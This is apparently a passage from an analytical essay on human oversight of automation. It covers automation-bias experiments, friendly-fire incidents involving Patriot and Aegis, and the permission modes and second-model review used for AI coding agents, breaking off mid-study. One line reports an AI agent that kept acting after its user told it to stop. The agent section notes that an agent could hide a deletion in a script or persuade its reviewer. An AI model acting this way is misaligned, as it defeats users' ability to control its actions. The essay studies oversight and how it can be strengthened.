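The aids helped when they were right, and the most automated one helped most. Students with any aid diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91 per cent for those without one. Students with the most automated aid also kept the oxygen level in its proper range for longer.

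Only this last group had difficulty returning to manual work. These students could still diagnose faults, but they had become no better at keeping the oxygen in range during a repair, whereas the other two groups had improved with practice. The result supports a narrow version of the argument, that people get worse, or fail to get better, at the specific task the machine does for them. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak. The difference was statistically significant when they pooled the two less automated groups, and the participants were beginners who had worked for only a few hours, hardly long enough to acquire a skill they could lose.

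Automation bias did not differ significantly between the aids. Between 36 and 50 per cent of the students using each aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Complacency also appeared at every level of automation, as all three groups gradually opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. The most automated group was more complacent than the others only with the hardest faults. Checking these fully meant trying out a control as well as reading the displays, and students in that group tended not to try the control.

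Students made errors by following the aid that only diagnosed about as often as by following the one that could also act on the life-support system. This suggests that automation bias is not limited to machines that act, though people often treat it that way. An organisation that restricts a program to giving advice may therefore keep people in practice at carrying out the work without making them better at spotting bad advice.

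With 14 students per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the aids, and other researchers have found one. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wing or the tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Wrong information from either made pilots perform worse than with no aid, but the aid that recommended an action did more harm. So there is good evidence that bias occurs at low levels of automation, but it's still uncertain whether it grows at higher levels.

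The second experiment in the same article cannot settle this, because all the students used the most automated aid. Its design and figures match those of the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, so it is not new evidence, but it is useful for comparison. Among its students who had never seen the aid fail, 20 per cent accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 36 per cent of those who used the same aid in the first experiment. This difference is about as large as the difference between groups using different aids.

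### A veto might help people stay involved

Lorenz and colleagues (2002) had earlier used essentially the same task to test an aid that, unlike these, acted unless a person vetoed it. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, students with this aid returned to manual work better after the aid failed completely than students whose aid only diagnosed faults and recommended actions. They also spent more time checking the diagnoses. This is the opposite of what people who argue against high automation would expect.

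Timing may explain the better recovery with the veto aid. That aid always waited a fixed time before acting, so students gained nothing by hurrying and could use the time to look around. Under consent, a quick confirmation starts the repair sooner, and the students in Manzey's most automated group did confirm sooner than the others. Manzey and colleagues doubt that the veto itself caused the better recovery, because time pressure differed between the aids and the students also improved a great deal with practice. An experiment could test this by making people wait equally long under both arrangements.

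### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They found that more automation went with better performance in routine work and worse performance when the automation failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall farther. Automation counted as higher if the machine did more at a given stage of the work or took over a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

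| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after returning to manual work | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is +1 if the measure rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step, so the negative figure for workload means that people tended to find the work less demanding with more automation. For example, Manzey's three aids form three pairs. Two pairs ran against the more automated aid, because its users controlled the system worse afterwards than either of the other groups, and the remaining pair was a tie. With the usual correction for ties, tau is:

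(0 − 2)/√(3 × 2) = −0.82

This looks like a very strong effect, although Manzey and colleagues had called the evidence weak. Tau uses only the order of the results, so a small but significant difference counts as much as a large one. Onnasch and colleagues used rankings because few of the experiments had reported effect sizes. Their averages therefore indicate the direction of the effect, but not how much worse people become.

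Even the direction of the effect is less certain when automation fails than during routine work. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a return to manual work, five pointed to worse performance with more automation, three showed essentially no relationship, and one pointed to better performance.

Onnasch and colleagues also reported that the harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Among the six experiments that crossed this threshold, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. The computer chooses the action under both consent and veto arrangements, so if the threshold is real, both already include the most harmful step.

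However, the published figures imply that only two of those six experiments measured a return to manual work: Manzey's and another by the same three researchers. In Manzey's experiment, students whose aid listed the actions to take improved just as those given only a diagnosis did. Problems began when the aid carried out the actions. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a threshold between choosing actions and carrying them out than for the one it helped to establish, between diagnosing and choosing.

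### Trained operators in realistic simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning object that designers can learn little about nuclear plants from experiments on students. Only 4 of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and in one of those the participants were military personnel doing an unfamiliar task. Only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a return to manual work, and it found no effect.

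Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts come from a long series of experiments with plant operators. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists simulator studies going back to 1997. In one, licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant followed procedures automated at four different levels. The level made no difference to routine performance or workload, but the operators' awareness was better with more automation.

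These results are evidence against the claims about awareness and routine work. The comparison that Jamieson and Skraaning published includes no result from this experiment for a return to manual work, so these results don't test the claim that matters most for a supervisor who has to step in.

Jamieson and Skraaning tested the predicted trade-off with expert operators in a full nuclear simulator and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that they did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replying that the simulation and the measures were too limited to support this conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and remained sceptical that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work.

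Both sides could be partly right. Licensed operators train regularly in simulators and work in crews, so they may keep abilities that a student with a few hours' training never had. This would fit Bainbridge's account, in which practice protects people from the effects of automation. It would also mean that knowing the level of automation is not enough to predict how well a person will step in.

### Kaber's defence of the levels

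David Kaber, who ran the experiment with the boxes, has defended the levels framework. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's reply to him, he concedes that the experiments conflict and that existing models may describe operators of complex systems poorly. He wants more detailed models and more realistic research, but he considers the levels useful and warns against discarding them before something better exists. He also points out that the Society of Automotive Engineers has adopted a set of levels for automated driving. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, takes a similar position, arguing that adjusting the trade-off model can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

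Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly is not useful, and that adding detail will not fix it if its basic concepts are wrong. They cite a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had given their pilots a strict hierarchy of automation levels. Several airlines abandoned it because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that do not fit a hierarchy. Nobody at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

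These examples show that one number describes a complicated system badly, but not that people recover from failures equally well whatever the machine was doing. Kaber's defence is more persuasive if the levels are only a vocabulary, because an engineer can use them to specify whether a computer waits for consent without believing that each higher level makes the operator less able to take over.

### Evidence on loss of skill

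Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a few hours in a laboratory may understate effects that develop over months and years at work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined a longer period in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They compared bowel examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland during the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

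The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less well without it. But critics note that the total number of examinations nearly doubled after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have searched less well because they were busier. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, and the patients in the two periods could have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The study therefore gives a reason to worry about loss of skill but does not establish that it occurred.

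If the effect is real, it weakens the argument that high automation in particular leaves people less able to step in, because the AI only highlighted things on the screen and the doctor decided what to do and did it. Manzey's students, by contrast, kept their ability to diagnose after using an aid that diagnosed for them, perhaps because they still opened nearly all the readings needed for each diagnosis and so kept practising. A doctor who waits for a highlight gets less practice at searching, even though the system is far below the upper levels of automation.

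### Varying how far an AI system acts

More recent studies of AI systems often measure routine use without testing what happens when the system fails. For *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance*, a master's student's project that was not peer-reviewed, Qasemzadeh (2026) had 160 people start registering for exams on a website. Some chose their exams themselves, some received a suggestion they could edit, and some received a finished selection they could accept, reject or replace.

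Among people who finished the task, the median time was 27 seconds by hand, 18 with an editable suggestion and 11 with a finished selection. Of those working by hand, 45 per cent abandoned the task, compared with 33 per cent of those with an editable suggestion and 17 per cent of those with a finished selection. About nine in ten people in every group intervened at least once. People working by hand intervened more often, partly because Qasemzadeh counted each change to the form as an intervention and they had to fill in the form themselves.

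The project doesn't describe any deliberate errors by the AI or any point at which it stopped working. It therefore supports the uncontroversial part of the lumberjack effect, that automation makes routine work easier, but doesn't test whether more automation leaves people less able to step in when it fails. A better test would let people use the system for several weeks, withdraw it without warning, and compare how well they complete the task.

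### Keeping people able to take over

Norman argues in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the trouble comes from poor feedback rather than too much automation. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The crew did not notice the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting its effects until they are beyond control.

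Flying by hand would probably have revealed the problem, because the pilot would have had to make the corrections. But a display showing how much the autopilot was correcting could have revealed it too, without reducing automation. According to NASA teaching slides, failures are worse at higher degrees of automation, but making the system more transparent may reduce the harm. Transparency can help people who have lost awareness of what the system is doing, but it won't help someone who understands the problem and has forgotten how to fix it.

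To prevent loss of skill, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or providing simulators where this is impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so she recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems instead of only fixed responses. She says the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice at work. A company that automates to save on staff may be reluctant to spend the savings on training.

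Other failures happen too fast for practice to help. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when stopping is simple and inexpensive. If the process can't stop safely and a person has only seconds to respond, the response must be automatic and reliable. She concludes that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

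## What a veto needs in order to be control

A supervisor can be alert, skilled and suspicious of a machine and still have no influence over what it does. Suppose a travel program sends notice of a planned purchase to an email address the traveller no longer checks, or buys the ticket after she has pressed "cancel". Her right to object doesn't help her in either case. A right to object gives a supervisor control over an action only if a supervisor who would judge the action wrong is in a position to prevent it.

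### Five conditions

To be in that position, supervisors must know that the action is coming, understand it well enough to judge it, have time to respond, have a working way to stop it, and be able to object without undue burden. Any one of these conditions can fail on its own. Suppose the program is about to buy a ticket for Tuesday, but the traveller's meeting is on Monday and she would cancel if she realised.

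She may not know that the purchase is coming. The program sends a clear message a day ahead, with a working cancel button and no penalty for using it, but the message goes into a folder of automatic notices that she opens once a week.

She may see the message but not understand it. If it gives only a booking code and a fare, she can't check the flight against her calendar. She needs to know which day she would fly, but not how the program ranks airlines, so judging an action can take much less knowledge than understanding the machine. The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment often lacked even the knowledge to judge what the flight computer was doing when it did more than they had asked.

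A clear message may arrive too late. If it appears ten seconds before the purchase and she needs a minute to check the date, she will object after the program has paid. The veto window has to be long enough for her to notice the message, read it, check it, decide and press the button. A clearer display would let her check faster, so it could sometimes replace a longer window.

The stop button may not work. She presses it with hours to spare, but it only removes the booking from her screen, and the order still goes to the airline. At least one AI agent has kept going after its user told it to stop.

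Even when the button works, the consequences of pressing it may deter a person from objecting. If an operator's employer demands a written justification for every cancellation and counts cancellations in her annual review, she may let a doubtful ticket through. Some burden is reasonable, since an objection can delay other people's work, but even a small one can matter, as it did in the labelling experiment by Beck and colleagues. In a war, an operator who refuses to fire may be killed as a result.

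A wrong action gets through if any of the five conditions fails. The earlier formula for a veto covers only the first three. If each condition holds in 90 per cent of the cases in which the ones before it hold, the supervisor stops 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the wrong actions. If objecting is so burdensome that the last condition holds in only 10 per cent of such cases, the figure falls to about 7 per cent, and it would rise only to 10 per cent even if the other four conditions always held.

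### Software the pilots had not heard of

Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners show that a working override may do little to help people who do not know what they are overriding. Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS to keep the aircraft stable and prevent stalls. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, faulty sensor readings led the software to push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

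Pilots could override the software, but Boeing had not communicated the change well, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report cites a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that pilots responded differently on each of three flights, two that crashed and one that narrowly avoided crashing. The Board also found that their responses did not match those Boeing had assumed when it assessed how dangerous a malfunction would be.

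The pilots could feel the nose going down, so they knew something was wrong. To stop it permanently, they also had to work out which system was responsible, which is hard for someone who has never heard of the system. Boeing had assumed that pilots would understand more than it had told them. This explains the Lion Air crash better than the Ethiopian one, because Boeing had described the software to airlines before the Ethiopian crash.

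The software also did not alert the pilots before it acted, so they never had a veto in the strict sense. They could only counteract an action it had already started, and they had less time with each new attempt.

### Patriot's two modes

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, can either require an operator's consent to fire or give the operator a veto. Hawley (2017) describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years' experience with such systems, much of it as an Army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out threats but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes, the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

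Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify objects. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Critics disputed how many missiles they had hit, but the Army emerged from the war confident in the system. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

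In 1992, Hawley had urged caution in an unpublished draft of what became *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). He recalls that a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him the draft had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. So he is an unusually well-informed witness to the events of that year, but he also has a long-standing position to defend.

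### The loss of a British Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. Their crews had no general air-defence role, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British board of inquiry found that as the aircraft began its descent, its flight path met the criteria Patriot's computer used to recognise an anti-radiation missile (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). These criteria were very broad because they covered many missiles found around the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have.

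The Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit display may not have shown the fault. Coalition aircraft also carried a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had only a limited picture of nearby air traffic. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, which here means that the battery was working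 on its own rather than that the computer was acting by itself.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

US Central Command's investigators found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed the existing procedures and rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed those rules among the causes because they did not prevent a crew from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile. Following a procedure is poor evidence that someone had control if the procedure leads to the wrong action.

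### The loss of a US Navy F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. Hawley explains that they left the computers in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Eleven days later, on 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track on the radar, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker looked for the reported missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

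The standby arrangement was an improvised form of consent. But the step that gave consent looked like part of getting ready, and the director, who either did not know or did not remember what it would do, authorised a launch without intending to. Hawley's account shows that a safeguard added in a hurry can create a new way to make the mistake it is supposed to prevent.

### Which mode each crew was using

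The evidence suggests that the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode when it shot down the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, and The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) quotes a senior British defence source who attributed the accident to "human intervention". Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. But the British summary does not name the mode, and Hawley writes that after the Tornado the system could "remain" in automatic, which suggests he thinks it was already in automatic.

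In the F/A-18 case, Hawley states that the batteries were in automatic mode. Other accounts describe a more direct human role. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*, an operator fired two missiles at the aircraft. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that a military investigation traced the loss to operators at two batteries. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigators also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, though the published summary did not explain how.

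Hawley's account is the most detailed, and it partly explains the others, because a person did give the order that led to the launch. Although neither conclusion is certain, the people who shot down the Tornado seem to have deliberately approved an attack on what turned out to be the wrong target, while the batteries that shot down the F/A-18 seem to have fired automatically after an order that nobody meant as permission to fire.

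On this reading, the five conditions held as follows.

| Condition | Tornado: the Patriot crew | F/A-18: the tactical director |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the action was coming | Yes | No |
| Understood it well enough to judge | No | No |
| Had time | About a minute | Disputed |
| Had a stop that worked | Yes, by not firing | Yes in principle, by aborting the missile in flight |
| Could object without undue cost | Doubtful | Doubtful |

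The clearest failure in both cases was a lack of understanding. The people in charge thought they faced a missile because the computer had classified it as one, and they had little independent evidence. An extra stop button would not have helped them. Refusing was also dangerous if the computer was right, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the people who fired on the Tornado, and a real ballistic missile could have killed the people the director was there to protect.

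The dispute over time is about what the director could have done after the launch. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because it thought he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubts that the launch crew even knew they had engaged an F/A-18. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) gives Hawley's view some support, because it analyses the Tornado loss with a method that treats an operator's error as a product of the working environment. A reprimand might make the next director more careful, but it would not give him evidence that a track was false.

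### Why trusting the system seemed reasonable

Patriot performed well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. But an operator deciding whether to fire needs to know how often the system is wrong when it reports a missile. Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so 2 of the 11 targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft.

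Both figures describe the same performance. There were so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles that even rare mistakes about aircraft made up a large share of the apparent threats. The Defense Science Board makes the same point, noting that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile and that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The true share of false alarms may have been higher than 18 per cent, because the 11 engagements leave out any false tracks that crews rejected.

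The board identified three shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. The coalition's air-defence systems did not reliably share information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust its software, which suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

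Hawley agrees with much of this diagnosis but is less hopeful about the remedy. US policy required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in his experience officials would claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The general who asked for his help after the losses described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that even a well-trained crew can stay vigilant enough to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

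The design of a veto should depend on why operators fail. If they lack information and authority, giving them more of both should help, but if nobody can do the job well for long, designers need to make the job smaller. The Tornado shootdown supports the first explanation, since the Patriot crew might have recognised a friendly aircraft if they had had better information about the airspace. That information helps only if somebody is alert enough to use it in an emergency.

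### The Navy's different approach

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job at sea and offers similar settings. In one, Kahn and colleagues explain, it identifies threats and notifies the crew, who must engage them manually. In another, called Auto-Special, it fires automatically at threats that meet set parameters unless a person halts it.

The Army trained Patriot crews to trust the system, but the Navy taught Aegis crews to question theirs and made them responsible for the result. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned them that the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning.

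Of the five conditions, the Navy's approach should mainly improve understanding, because people who identify a track themselves have grounds to disagree with the computer. It also makes it easier to object, since questioning the machine is part of the job. But under the same manual, crews were to assume that a contact was an enemy if they had little time and could not get the correct IFF response. A crew following that instruction might well have fired at the Tornado.

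Kahn and colleagues treat Patriot and Aegis as largely similar systems and attribute the contrast to the organisations. This is plausible, but their comparison shows that an Aegis crew can separately switch on automatic queries, identification and the removal of false tracks, whereas Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing. The Navy's emphasis on human judgement may therefore depend partly on equipment that gives crews more opportunities to exercise it.

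### When people decided and were wrong

In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another US warship, the USS Stark, the year before.

According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and had identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew reported a descending military one. They knew they were about to fire and could have chosen not to. They had the information they needed but did not take it in.

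The Patriot crews trusted the machine too much, but here more trust would have helped. The case is a fair objection to the idea that weapons become safer simply because people make the decisions. It also shows that people can have control and still be wrong. The captain and crew had far more influence over the outcome than the tactical director who accidentally shot down the F/A-18, and they made a much deadlier mistake.

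A more recent case further complicates the comparison with the Army. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the first missile hit its target after both crew members had ejected, and the second narrowly missed. The cruiser had targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

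The identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, yet people on the Gettysburg believed both were working. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and someone had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. An order might not have saved the first jet, but it would have mattered if the ship had gone on to fire at the third.

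Seck does not state which mode Aegis was in, so the case is not clear evidence against either consent or a veto. The U.S. Navy lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" as one of the causes, meaning that people on board did not challenge the decision strongly enough. Sailors trained to question a machine may still be reluctant to question their captain.

There were too few incidents to show whether the Army or the Navy had the safer practice. The two services also faced different threats, and the number of mistakes means little unless we know how often crews had a chance to make one.

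### When waiting for a person means no defence

The strongest argument for letting Patriot fire automatically is that a ballistic missile may arrive before a person can decide. If examining a target takes 40 seconds and the crew must fire within 20, requiring consent has the same effect as switching the system off. Hawley and colleagues consider modern air defence too fast and complex to do without automation. Even in his later, more critical account, Hawley supports a high degree of automation against many missiles at once, when operators who insisted on examining every target could be overwhelmed.

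The figures from 2003 give this argument some support. If requiring human approval had prevented every launch, the three airmen would have lived, but nine ballistic missiles would have got through. That would have been worse if the missiles had killed more than three people. Nobody can know whether they would have, but crews defending troops and bases had good reason to fear it.

However, this comparison leaves out the options between firing at everything and firing at nothing. A crew can approve shots at slower or more doubtful targets and let the computer handle ballistic missiles. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute, and the computer would probably have reclassified the target if they had waited. Waiting would still have risked their own lives, but the need to decide within seconds does not explain why they fired when they did.

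The F/A-18 is a harder case, because the false track looked like the kind of threat that justifies automatic fire. A rule allowing Patriot to fire automatically only at ballistic missiles would not have saved the pilot. Requiring two batteries to agree might not have helped either, since NBC News reports that two had misidentified the aircraft.

The need for speed can justify letting a machine act, but it cannot make the person watching a safeguard. People must exercise any control they have earlier, when they decide where the automatic mode may operate, for how long and against what. The British board, for example, called for much tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Like the traveller's standing rule about cheap tickets, such criteria work only in situations that somebody foresaw.

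The people who set these limits also need to know how many friendly aircraft are nearby. A setting that makes sense during a missile barrage with few friendly flights can be dangerous when there are thousands of friendly flights for every missile. Hawley mainly criticizes the Army for using a mode designed for the first situation in the second.

### What changed after 2003

The first change, putting the launchers on standby, failed within 11 days. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft during the invasion, but this didn't test the new rule, because crews had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at and launched nothing. Hawley points out that crews often have too little time to get such permission, and says similar restrictions were still in force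 in 2017.

Other recommendations were meant to give operators fewer wrong targets. The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the British inquiry wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning to work for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for a permanent repair of IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The advantage of these measures is that they don't depend on what a frightened crew does in a minute, but the trouble on the Gettysburg shows that IFF was still unreliable on at least some ships two decades later.

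The Army also added oversight to Patriot engagement decisions and changed how it trained crews. Training now included incidents like those of 2003, and trainees learned to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right. Learning to query the system should help with the second condition, because an operator who knows how to question a classification can draw on more information than the symbol on the screen.

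But Hawley also reports that training had not become much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In operational tests of new Patriot software, crews continued to make mistakes like those of 2003, particularly in situations they had not trained for. He gives no figures, so the mistakes may have become rarer. Still, the tests are the most direct evidence available on whether the changes worked, and they suggest that crews got better at recognising a repeat of the 2003 accidents than at judging unfamiliar situations.

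## AI agents: approval, interruption and automated review

A Patriot missile crew might make a few decisions about whether to fire during a war. A programmer supervising an AI agent may have to decide dozens or hundreds of times a day whether to let it act, usually in the middle of other work. Most actions are harmless, but a few could delete a company's database. Companies that make agents offer several ways to handle these decisions, and in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began having a second model make most of them by default.

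### How an agent asks for permission

A language model produces text, which can include structured requests to use tools, such as a command to delete a file on the user's computer. A separate program, often called a harness, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next request. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one session. Because each request goes through the harness, the harness can ask the user for approval before running it.

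Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, has six permission modes. The table follows the product's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, as of December 2026. Anthropic doesn't use the ten-level scale, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | Place on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in its working folders and take a few other minor actions | Level 5 for most edits, commands and network access |
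| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands | Level 7 for those, level 5 for most others |
| Plan | Read files, and run commands that a second model approves, while preparing a plan | Level 5 for the plan |
| Auto | Nearly everything, if a second model does not block it | Level 7 |
| Don't ask | Use tools the user has approved in advance; the harness refuses nearly everything else | Level 7 for those tools |
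| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with almost no checks | Level 7 |

Users can add standing rules to these modes. An "allow" rule approves a class of actions in advance, an "ask" rule requires the agent to request approval each time, and a "deny" rule forbids the action. Deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses permissions.

Auto mode and bypass mode are both at level 7, because in both the computer acts and then shows the user what it did. The scale describes only the relationship between a person and a computer, so it doesn't account for a second computer checking the first. None of the six modes is strictly a veto arrangement, since none announces an action and waits for an objection. But users can interrupt the agent, which in a long task gives them a veto over the remaining steps.

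The starting mode matters because many people never change it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its main individual and team subscriptions would start in auto mode from 14 August. On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, extending it to people who don't write software. By December, up-to-date versions of Claude Code started sessions in auto mode by default in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on any subscription.

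### How the second model decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version of the system. Some actions skip the second model's review, such as searching files or editing them inside the project folder, where the user can inspect the changes later. The second model reviews all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

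The model starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the model examines it again and reasons at greater length. It checks what the action would really do, so an agent should not be able to hide a deletion inside a harmless-looking script. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and the agent prepares to delete them from a shared server, the model should block the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

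The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. People who approve requests usually have no such protection from the kind of persuasive explanations that Bansal and colleagues studied.

When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to asking the user.

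### What people approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 per cent of requests if only 3 per cent were bad.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do read some of what the agent shows them. But they have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. A user may prefer a different design, whereas she's unlikely to care which command the agent uses to list files. A plan can also determine the next hour's work, so it's worth a few minutes' attention. The contrast between plans and commands suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones, but it can't show whether they would recognise a dangerous command if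 they read it.

Many users have also set their agents to ask for approval less often. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Most of these rules were very broad, often allowing any program written in a language such as Python, which can do almost anything on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Automated review is therefore often used where commands would otherwise run without any review.

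### The experiment with paid testers

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

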